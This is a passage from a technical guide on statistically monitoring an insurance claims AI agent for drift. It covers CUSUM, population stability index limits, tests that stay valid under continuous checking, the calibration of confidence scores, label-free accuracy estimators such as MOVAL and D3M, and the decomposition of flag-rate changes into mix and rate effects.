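Raising the level by one point adds about 105 claims to the detection delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. At 1,000 claims a day, level 5 would give a false alarm every 20 days, which is probably too often. Level 7 would give one every 150 days and still detect the change within a day.

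These figures assume the baseline is correct. If the agent's true rate in the pilot was 8.4%, which is well within the error of a 20-day average, false alarms at level 5 would be about twice as frequent. Variation between days causes even more false alarms. A single day with 110 flags adds 5.0 to the total, enough to trigger an alarm at level 5, and with a daily standard deviation of 1.5 points, about one day in 44 would have at least that many flags even if nothing had changed. The insurer should therefore set the level by replaying normal days from its own log in random order and counting the false alarms.

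The insurer also has to choose which change to look for. A total designed for 12% rises on average only when the true rate is above 9.9%, so the test could miss a lasting rise to 9% for a long time. A total designed for 9% would take about 7,600 claims, or eight days, to detect that rise at level 5. Neuburger and colleagues recommend designing the test for the smallest change worth detecting. They also explain that a CUSUM detects changes in only one direction. To notice an agent that has stopped flagging bad claims, the insurer needs a second total that rises when flags become rarer.

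Neuburger and colleagues compared the methods at settings that gave one false alarm in roughly 10,000 patients. One of them was the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which updates an average after each case and gives older cases less and less weight. For a baseline of 10%, close to the insurer's 8%, the average numbers of patients until detection were:

| | Control chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
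|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to 15% | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| Rise to 20% | 200 | 170 | 70 |

The CUSUM was fastest in both cases, but its total is harder to interpret than a rate. An insurer can sensibly use a CUSUM to trigger the alarm and show its staff a control chart.

### The population stability index

Many monitoring tools, especially in banking, report the population stability index (PSI) instead. It compares the share of cases in each category at baseline, *q*, with the current share, *p*:

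PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

For flagged claims, this gives (0.12 − 0.08) × ln(1.5) = 0.0162. For unflagged claims, it gives (0.88 − 0.92) × ln(0.957) = 0.0018, so the PSI is about 0.018. By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. By this rule, the insurer's flag rate is stable, even though it has risen by half. The rate would have to reach about 18.5% for a PSI of 0.1 and 26% for a PSI of 0.25.

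*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and limits of the population stability index to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. Lewis used the limits in an example about the distribution of applicants' credit scores, and did not derive them from sample size or from any particular size of shift. *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) also notes that banks use the limits without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The limits vary between sources, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

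The PSI alone can't show whether a change is more than chance, because it measures the average evidence per case. In the example, it is about 0.018 (the sum of the two CUSUM averages, 0.0095 and 0.0085) whether the insurer has seen 100 claims at 12% or 100,000, although 100,000 claims are far stronger evidence of a change. The PSI that chance alone produces gets smaller as the number of cases grows. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is the number of categories minus one. Chance therefore produces an average PSI of about 0.18 with 50 cases in ten categories, but only about 0.001 with 1,000 cases in two categories.

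In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 cases, ten equal categories and no change, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples. With 500 cases and a real shift equivalent to a PSI of 0.1, it did so in only 0.03%. Potgieter and colleagues present the second result as a failure to detect change, which seems slightly unfair, because a shift of 0.1 is not supposed to cross a limit of 0.25. The false alarms in the first result are a more serious problem for anyone who applies the rule to a small group of claims.

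The remedy is to calculate the limit from the sample size. With 1,000 claims a day and two categories, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.0038 on only 5% of days, and 0.018 is nearly five times that. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple simulation method that works for any measure. The insurer draws many random samples, each the size of a day's claims, from the baseline shares, calculates the measure for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% exceed. This still treats claims as independent, so resampling whole days from the log would be better.

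### When the agent has several recommendations

The total flag rate can stay the same while the mix of flags changes. Suppose that in the pilot the agent recommended paying 80% of claims, requesting documents for 12%, holding 6% for review and refusing 2%. Holds and refusals count as flags. On a later day it recommends holding 4% and refusing 4%. The flag rate is still 8%, but the share of policyholders facing a refusal has doubled.

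The chi-squared test compares the counts in all categories at once. For each category, the insurer squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

| Recommendation | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Request documents | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Hold for review | 60 | 40 | 6.7 |
| Refuse | 20 | 40 | 20.0 |

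The total is 26.7. With four categories, chance alone would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time and above 16.3 only 0.1% of the time, so the change is very unlikely to be chance. The categories that contribute most to the total are the ones to look at first. As a rule of thumb, each expected count should be at least five, so rarer categories need longer periods or have to be merged with others. If the counts vary from day to day more than chance allows, the test will give too many alarms, as the narrow control limits did.

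Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It averages the old and new shares, calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each set from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. Kullback-Leibler divergence is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*), where *p* is a share in the set and *m* is the matching averaged share. The result is 0 for identical sets and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. It is about 0.0027 for the change in recommendations above and 0.0022 for the rise in flags from 8% to 12%. For small shifts it is roughly an eighth of the PSI, so the two need different limits. Some software uses a different logarithm or reports the square root, which also changes the values.

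As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the standard PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the periods, which would happen as soon as the agent made a recommendation it had never made in the pilot. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the advantage of staying finite. But it only measures the distance between the two periods' distributions, so the insurer needs a simulation or a test to learn whether chance could explain that distance.

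CUSUM can also handle several categories by adding a separate logarithm for each recommendation. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) cites work in public health surveillance in which this version outperformed methods that treat the categories as a continuous measure.

### Looking often and at many measures

The false alarm rates so far apply to one measure. An insurer that breaks flags down by claim type, region and recommendation can easily have 20 measures. If these are independent and the insurer checks them against three-standard-error limits on each of 250 working days a year, it should expect 20 × 250 × 0.0027, or about 13, false alarms a year. Real measures overlap, so false alarms will tend to come in clusters, which can make them look more convincing.

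The insurer could widen the limits to about 3.7 standard errors to have only one false alarm a year across all 20 measures, but it would then detect real changes later. It may do better to set alarms on only a few measures, such as the total flag rate and the rates for the largest claim types, and to check the others when it investigates.

Testing a single measure repeatedly causes the same problem. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the insurer runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. If the insurer tests each day's claims, a false alarm is more likely than not within 14 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this as a trap in model monitoring, because repeating a fixed-sample test indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable.

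In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms about an AI model that grades other models' answers. The grader repeatedly rescored a fixed collection of answers that humans had also rated. After every new observation, a test at the 5% level compared the grader's recent scores with the baseline. When nothing had changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. These conditions were ideal because the answers were drawn at random from the same collection. False alarms would probably be more common with a flag rate that also varies with the weather.

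### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Some statistical tests allow for continuous checking, and many of them work like a bet. Suppose somebody starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the flag rate is still 8%. Every flag multiplies the money by 1.5, and every non-flag multiplies it by 0.957. If the rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 ≈ 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such bets, then implies that the money has at most a one in 20 chance of *ever* reaching £20. The insurer can therefore check after every claim and raise an alarm at £20, with a total false alarm risk of no more than 5%.

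Companies already use such methods in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, proposed them because people watch the results as they come in and stop the test when they like them. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe a version that Adobe built into a commercial product and compared with traditional methods on thousands of real experiments.

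In Li's comparison, a betting test gave false alarms in only 3% of the unchanged runs. When Li replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model, the test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM that Li had calibrated on unchanged runs, also gave few false alarms but detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs. This is one author's comparison of a proposed method with its rivals on a single kind of task, so it does not show that betting tests are generally more sensitive.

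The simple bet works poorly for an agent that behaves normally for months before it changes, because the bettor steadily loses money while the rate is 8%. After 20 days at that rate, so little would be left that reaching £20 would take about 18 days at 12%. The logarithm of the bettor's money is the CUSUM total without the floor at zero.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by continually starting new bets, then either adding up the winnings or following the most successful bet. Their method guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, which is less strict than limiting the chance of ever raising one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods with the stricter guarantee often take longer to detect a change. An insurer that plans to run its agent for years can tolerate an occasional false alarm,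 so a minimum average time is probably the better choice.

These guarantees don't help if the assumption behind the bet is wrong. A stormy day on which the agent correctly flags 11% of claims is evidence against a constant 8%, and the bettor will win money from it. The insurer can allow for ordinary variation between days by betting once a day on the daily rate. For example, it could multiply the money by 1 + 10 × (rate − 0.08), which is 1.4 on a day at 12% and 0.7 on a day at 5%. The guarantee then holds however much the days vary, as long as the expected rate for each day, given the days before it, is no more than 8%. A week of storms would violate that condition. This method is also slower. It needs about nine days at 12% to reach £20, compared with about three for the daily chart with the wider limits.

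### Statistical and practical importance

With enough claims, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% male when it developed a model and are 50.5% male in a later sample of 100,000. By a standard test, chance would produce a difference this large only 0.15% of the time, yet few people would rebuild a model because of it. Similarly, if the insurer compared two years of 250,000 claims each, a rise in the flag rate from 8.0% to 8.2% would be 2.6 standard errors, but reviewers would get only two more claims a day.

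An important change can also be statistically insignificant. If a rare claim type has 50 cases a week and the agent's flags rise from four to eight, the rate has doubled, but the difference is only 2.1 standard errors.

du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure of effect size, which does not depend on the number of cases. With two categories, it is the change in the rate divided by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the baseline rate. For the insurer it is 0.04/0.27, or about 0.15. The authors recommend treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant, so this rule would report the change that the customary PSI limit dismisses. But they chose 0.1 on the basis of a few simulated credit populations, and it has no special authority for insurance claims.

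Potgieter and colleagues' solution is better because it tests whether the true shift is larger than the operator has decided it can tolerate. The insurer earlier chose a tolerance of 1.5 points, so it tests whether the flag rate is above 9.5%. Given the observed variation between days, a single day at 12% is 1.7 standard deviations above that threshold, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the rate averages 12% over five days, and the days are independent, the average is 3.7 standard errors above the threshold. The insurer can then be confident that the change is both real and large enough to matter.

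## What does a change in the confidence scores mean?

Unlike reviewers' verdicts, confidence scores arrive with every decision, including those on the 920 claims a day that nobody reviews. If the average score falls while the flag rate rises to 12%, the insurer might conclude that claims have become harder for the agent. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the software produces the score and how closely the score followed accuracy before the change.

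### Four kinds of score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the decision is a single word such as "flag", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence score. Operators can also use token probabilities to spot a changed model, but some providers don't disclose them. Token probabilities can mislead when an agent works in many steps. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an agent can choose the wrong tool early on and still end up highly confident in a wrong answer.

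A stated score is a percentage that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. An agreement score is the share of repeated runs that reach the same decision. With four runs, a yes-or-no decision can only score 50%, 75% or 100%. A score can also come from a separate model trained on past runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang and colleagues built one that uses 48 features of the token probabilities across a whole run, such as how they change from step to step.

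Researchers usually judge confidence scores by their expected calibration error and AUROC. To calculate the expected calibration error, they group decisions by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The AUROC is the chance that a random correct decision has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer a score of 80% and gets 80% of them right. Its calibration error is zero, but its scores are useless for finding the wrong answers because every answer has the same score.

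Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared several kinds of score from one model, Qwen3-32B, on four tasks that included judging film reviews and sorting questions by topic:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Scores that fall on the five most common values | Cost relative to no score |
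|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 28 points | 62% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated percentage | 24 points | 66% | 92% | 1.7 |
| Agreement of four runs | 30 points | 57% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Stated percentage, weighted by token probabilities | 23 points | 67% | 1% | 1.7 |

The weighted version averages over all the digits the model might have written, instead of using only the number it did write, such as "95". None of the four is well calibrated.

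The kinds of score also differ in how well they work on new cases. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), trained scoring models learn which kinds of question tend to be easy, and this knowledge stops helping when the mix of questions changes. The average token probability was less affected. But token probabilities also become less reliable on new cases. When *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models on maths problems in a different language from the calibration data, token probabilities had a calibration error of 14 points, compared with 8 for an agreement-based score.

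### How well calibrated are models and agents?

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration error ranged from 8 points for GPT-5.2 to 17 for Qwen3-30B. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 more often than any other value and was right on 85% of those questions.

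The differences between models can be much larger. In *LADDER* (2026), the error was 2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 58 for Mistral-7B. Two models from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-27B, had errors of 26 and 3 points. After an insurer upgrades its model, a score of 90% will therefore probably mean something different.

Language models that judge other people's work, as a claims agent does, also tend to give high confidence scores. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded students' answers. Between 21% and 26% of its grades were wrong, depending on the dataset, but fewer than 1% of its confidence scores were below 60%. Sending every grade with confidence below 50% to a person would therefore have caught almost none of the errors.

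Agents that carry out long tasks have done worse still. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
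| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

With only 100 tasks, none of these AUROC values is clearly better than guessing. The tasks were chosen from a benchmark on which leading models mostly failed, so the gap would probably be smaller on routine claims, and newer models may do better.

The study also shows that average confidence can easily change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When the inspecting agent was prompted to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for correct solutions and 12 points for wrong ones, although the solutions were the same. Claude's average estimate also fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, with a similar drop on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. An insurer that rewords its request for a score, or asks at a different step, could therefore see a large change in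 confidence with no change in the quality of decisions.

Calibration also gets worse as cases get harder. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents' stated confidence was off by 12 points on short factual questions, 45 on graduate-level science and 66 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions. Their trained scoring model cut these errors to 7, 10 and 3 points. But on the hardest set the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning that the agent usually fails on those questions.

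*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but need recalibration before being read as probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent by rewarding it for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. This made the scores a usable early warning of failure in two text-based game environments, but results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive.

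### Comparing whole distributions

The average score can stay the same while the scores themselves change a great deal. Suppose that the claims agent uses only three values:

| Stated confidence | Share of pilot claims | Share of claims on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% |

The mean is 90% both times, but a histogram, which shows the share of cases at each score, would reveal the change immediately.

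The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures such differences. For each score, the insurer calculates the share of claims at or below it in both periods. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, which here is 20 percentage points, at a score of 80%. With *n* claims in one period and *m* in the other, chance would produce a gap above 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)) about 5% of the time. That limit is 4.4 points for the 20,000 pilot claims and a single day's 1,000, so the 20-point gap is far larger than chance would explain.

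The formula assumes that claims are independent and that scores can take any value. Stated scores badly violate the second assumption. In Dai and Wang's study, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. With so many ties, the test raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more real changes. A chi-squared test on the number of claims at each value is a better choice, with the same allowance for differences between days as before.

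Asking for scores from 0 to 20 might also help. For every model in the study, scores on that scale separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than scores from 0 to 100. The insurer should choose the scale before the pilot, since changing it later would make the old scores useless for comparison.

### Small shifts near the cut-off

Some operators use the confidence score to decide which cases to flag. Suppose that the insurer's software flags every claim for which the agent's confidence in paying is below 90%. In the pilot, 80 claims a day score 85% or less and another 40 score exactly 90%. After a small edit to the prompt, the agent gives those 40 claims 85% instead. The flag rate jumps from 8% to 12%, although the average score falls by only 0.2 points. The largest gap between the two distributions is 4 percentage points, so even the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would miss the change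 in a single day's claims. It would detect the change in a week of 5,000 claims, when the smallest gap it can detect drops to about 2.2 percentage points.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found similar jumps in real scores. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence scores, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next cut-off rejected 39.7% and raised accuracy only to 98.7%. The weighted scores had at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, and using them to reject 28.1% of answers gave 98% accuracy.

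An insurer that uses a cut-off should therefore record how many claims have scores at or very close to it. If many do, a rise in the flag rate may come from a trivial change in how the model writes percentages.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The most ambitious use of confidence scores is to estimate accuracy in production without verdicts. Suppose the agent decided 90% of pilot claims correctly, instead of the 95% in the earlier example, and its average confidence was also 90%.

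One method estimates accuracy by averaging the calibrated scores. If the average falls to 84% in production, so does the estimated accuracy. This assumes that the scores remain calibrated, which is plausible if the insurer receives more ambiguous claims of a familiar kind and the agent gives them lower scores. If the scores were too high in the pilot, the insurer has to correct them before averaging them, for example by subtracting the average excess.

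The same approach can estimate other measures. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas, which here require the probability that each claim deserves a flag. The sum of these probabilities over the flagged claims estimates how many flags are correct, and the sum over the unflagged claims estimates how many bad claims the agent missed. In the example from the pilot, 80 flagged claims with an average probability of 50% give 40 correct flags, and 920 unflagged claims with an average of 1.1% give about 10 misses, so sensitivity is about 80%. If the true average among unflagged claims were 2.2%, there would be about 20 misses and sensitivity would be about 67%, so a calibration error of about one percentage point can change the estimate substantially.

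Average thresholded confidence, which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced, avoids the need for calibrated scores. It works in three steps:

- measure the error rate on the pilot claims, here 10%
- find the score below which exactly 10% of pilot claims fall, say 72%
- count the share of production claims below 72% and read it as the new error rate

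If 16% of production claims score below 72%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Some decisions below the cut-off are right and some above it are wrong, but in the pilot these two groups are the same size, so the share of decisions below the cut-off equals the error rate. The method assumes the two groups will also be the same size in production. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) presents a newer estimator that applies the same kind of threshold to the combined predictions of two models.

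Clustered scores can also make it impossible to set a cut-off where the share of claims below it matches the error rate. If 4% of pilot claims score below 90% and another 30% score exactly 90%, no cut-off has 10% of claims below it. The insurer would have to choose a cut-off with either 4% or 34% of claims below it.

### When the agent looks better and is worse

Suppose the provider replaces the model, and the agent now states 95% confidence on every claim while its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The average score rises from 90% to 95%, so averaging predicts an improvement. Average thresholded confidence is even further off, predicting 100% accuracy because no claim now scores below 72%. A distribution test would raise an alarm, but it can't show whether the agent got better or worse, and someone who sees only that confidence rose may well dismiss the alarm.

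Both methods fail because they rely on a relationship between scores and accuracy that the insurer measured on the old agent. A rise in confidence therefore deserves as much investigation as a fall. Confidence can rise without a change of model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* cites a survey which found that agents' stated confidence becomes inflated as the text they work from accumulates, so a claims agent that adds notes to its memory might gradually become overconfident.

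An unchanged agent can also be confidently wrong. If nobody updates its instructions after the exclusion of slow leaks described earlier, it will keep recommending payment with the same high scores, and estimates based on those scores will become unreliable, as Solozobov points out. A better formula can't fix this because, as Dey and colleagues show, two groups of cases can look identical to any method that doesn't use labels and still differ in accuracy at the same score.

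### MOVAL

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested these methods on image models and proposed an improved one, MOVAL. It calibrates the scores separately for each class the model can predict, then averages the results of three estimation methods. In the claims example with 95% accuracy, an agent that stated 95% confidence on every decision would be perfectly calibrated overall, but only 50% of its flags would be right, compared with 98.9% of its other decisions. MOVAL would correct the scores for these two groups separately.

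The classification tests used two sets of everyday photographs, with 10 and 100 classes, and one set of skin lesions with seven. Some classes were much rarer than others. For the photographs, the researchers created 95 artificial distortions per set. For the skin lesions, they used seven collections from other institutions. The table shows how far each estimate of accuracy was from the true accuracy, on average:

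| Method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw confidence | 32.6 points | 46.7 points | 20.8 points |
| Average of calibrated confidence | 6.5 points | 6.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 points | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
| MOVAL | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |

Raw confidence was nearly useless, and calibration removed most of the error. Across all three tasks, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average. If that held for claims, an estimated fall from 90% to 84% would be worth taking seriously, but a fall to 88% might just be estimation error. The study measured the size of these errors but not how often an alarm based on the estimates would be false.

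MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity and precision, which matter more to the insurer, were much worse. They were off by an average of 16 and 24 points respectively. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimate as only indicative when the class of interest is very rare or its prevalence has changed, as in the insurer's case. They designed the method for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner, and warn that it may fail if the population or the definition of a correct answer changes.

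### Monitoring through disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that raises an alarm when a model has probably got worse, without estimating its accuracy. The idea is that several models which all fit the old data will make the same predictions on familiar cases, but may make different ones on cases that the old data didn't prepare them for.

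D3M trains a classifier whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. It draws many variants from that range and applies them to batches of ordinary cases. For each batch, it records the largest share of cases on which any single variant disagrees with the main model. In production, it repeats this on new cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the ordinary batches.

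The researchers tested it on three shifts that were known to make models worse. These were the rates at which it detected them:

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newer collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron, an older disagreement method that needs the original training data in production, did better than D3M in six of these nine comparisons. D3M's results also varied widely between repeated runs, especially for the heart patients. D3M has a setting that controls how varied the predictions are, and a poor value can make it raise an alarm on every batch.

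The fourth test, the most relevant to false alarms, used a model that predicts from hospital records which patients will die within 14 days. Trained on records from before 2018, the model performed almost as well on later half-year periods. D3M raised few alarms over those periods, while several methods that look for any change in the data raised more. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and older patients were added, its performance fell, and D3M detected this about as well as competing methods. D3M's main advantage is that it can ignore harmless shifts. However, its mathematical guarantee assumes that the right answers stay the same, and D3M would not detect the new exclusion for slow leaks, which changes them.

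### From classifiers to agents

The reasoning behind these methods applies to any system that produces scores, but the evidence comes almost entirely from classifiers. Li and colleagues leave foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, for future work, and Nguyen and colleagues tested only image and patient-data models. MOVAL requires access to the model's raw numerical outputs, and D3M requires training the model's last layer. An insurer that rents its model from a provider usually can't get those outputs or train that layer.

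It could use stated percentages in the estimation methods instead, but the clustering makes this doubtful. A cut-off chosen on one set of questions may also work poorly on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a cut-off score above which a model's answers were reliable enough to accept, then applied it to another set of questions. For two of the models it tested, no answer in the new set scored above the cut-off.

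Disagreement between several language models is a natural substitute for disagreement between D3M's variants, but the models may make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict whether a task would succeed, all three gave the same answer on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared answers were correct.

Rare errors also make calibration difficult. Li and colleagues found that about 60 labelled cases per class were enough to calibrate MOVAL on photographs. Among 60 unflagged claims in the pilot, the insurer should expect fewer than one mistake, which is too few for calibration. It would need to label several thousand unflagged claims to find 50 mistakes.

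Before relying on these estimates, the insurer can test them on pilot claims that reviewers have already judged. It could calibrate the scores on water damage claims, use them to estimate the agent's accuracy on theft claims, and compare that estimate with the accuracy calculated from the reviewers' verdicts. If the method fails when moving between two ordinary types of claim, it is unlikely to work for a new kind of fraud.

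## Can production records alone separate a changed environment from a worse agent?

Production records alone usually can't separate a changed environment from a worse agent, because very different mixtures of correct and mistaken flags can produce the same 12% flag rate. The insurer can still use the log to rule out some explanations, and it can narrow down the rest by adding assumptions or verified answers.

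### One flag rate, many explanations

Every flag is either correct or mistaken. The share of all claims that get a correct flag is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The share that get a mistaken flag is the proportion of claims that don't deserve one times the false positive rate. Together they make up the flag rate:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

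With the pilot's figures, this is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.042, or 8%. When the rate rises to 12%, the insurer knows the left side of the equation and none of the three quantities on the right. At least two simple explanations fit:

| | Pilot | More bad claims | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 10.3% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
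| Correct flags a day | 40 | 82 | 40 |
| Mistaken flags a day | 40 | 38 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 8% | 12% | 12% |

If bad claims have become more common, the agent is working as it did in the pilot and catching twice as many of them. If false alarms have increased instead, twice as many honest policyholders are waiting for their money. The flag rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but reviewers' verdicts could, because precision would be about two-thirds in the first and one-third in the second. A mixture is also possible, such as a prevalence of 7.5% with a false positive rate of 6.5%.

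Better detection alone can't have raised the flag rate to 12%. With the pilot's prevalence and false positive rate, the equation gives a flag rate of only 9% even if the agent catches every bad claim. There must therefore be more bad claims, more mistaken flags or both.

A steady flag rate is just as ambiguous. If prevalence doubled to 10% while sensitivity fell by half to 40%, the agent would flag 7.8% of claims, which would look normal on a control chart. But it would miss 60 bad claims a day instead of 10.

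### Splitting a change by case type

The log also records each claim's type, which helps if the types have very different flag rates. Suppose that 80% of the pilot's claims were routine and 20% complex, and that the agent flagged 4% of the routine claims and 24% of the complex ones. The overall flag rate was then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%. If complex claims grow to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 24% = 12%, even though the rate for each type stays the same, as in the earlier example of water damage and theft.

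Often both the mix and the rates change. Suppose that the mix is now 70% routine and 30% complex, and that the agent flags 6% and 26% of them, which also makes 12%. The standard way to divide up the rise is a decomposition that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. For each type, the mix effect is the change in its share times the average of its old and new flag rates. The rate effect is the change in its flag rate times the average of its old and new shares:

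| | Share of claims | Flag rate | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% → 70% | 4% → 6% | −0.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Complex | 20% → 30% | 24% → 26% | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Total | | 8% → 12% | +2 points | +2 points |

The mix accounts for 2 of the 4 points and the rates within types for the other 2.

Kitagawa used averages because the split can otherwise depend on which period's rates are used. If the agent still flagged 4% of routine claims but now flagged 30.7% of complex ones, the changed mix would account for 2.0 points using the pilot's rates and 2.7 using the current rates. Averaging gives 2.3, but this is only a sensible convention.

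A single day has too few claims for this calculation. With 700 routine and 300 complex claims, the standard error of the rate effect is about 0.9 points, so an effect of 2 points would be only suggestive. Over five days, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points if the claims are independent.

The mix effect doesn't always come from the environment, nor the rate effect from the agent. If the agent decides which claims are complex, a new prompt could move claims from one type to the other, which would make a change in the agent look like a change in the mix. The insurer should take the types from policyholders' forms or some other source that the agent can't influence.

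A change within a type may still come from the environment, because the flag-rate equation applies inside each type. The flag rate for routine claims could rise from 4% to 6% because somebody has edited the prompt, which is an agent change. It could also rise that much because of a change in the environment, such as the gang with the recycled invoices starting to file small claims or plumbers adopting the new billing app.

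Broad types can also hide a change in the mix of cases. Ecologists who estimate plankton populations from photographs group species into broader classes, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that a class often grows because one species within it has grown. Similarly, "routine claims" might include a growing share of claims for stolen bicycles, which the agent has always flagged more often than claims for broken windows. The flag rate for routine claims would then rise, and the insurer might wrongly suspect the agent.

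### Reweighting the pilot to resemble production

Sorting claims into finer types would reveal the bicycle claims, but the insurer would soon have too few claims for the number of types. Ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of claims the insurer receives in a day.

Reweighting can handle many features at once. The insurer gives each pilot claim a weight so that the weighted pilot resembles current production, and then calculates the flag rate of the weighted pilot. The result is an estimate of what the pilot's agent would have flagged in today's mix of claims. The usual procedure is:

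- pool the pilot claims with recent production claims
- train a classifier to estimate, from a claim's recorded features, the probability *p* that it came from production
- weight each pilot claim by *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the number of pilot claims and divided by the number of production claims
- compare the weighted pilot's flag rate with the actual one

If claim type is the only feature and the mix of routine and complex claims moves from 80/20 to 70/30, each routine claim in the pilot gets a weight of 0.875 and each complex claim a weight of 1.5. Weighting raises the pilot's flag rate from 8% to 10%, so the change in mix explains 2 points of the rise to 12% and leaves 2 unexplained, as before. This calculation doesn't require verified answers, because the agent's flags are already in the log.

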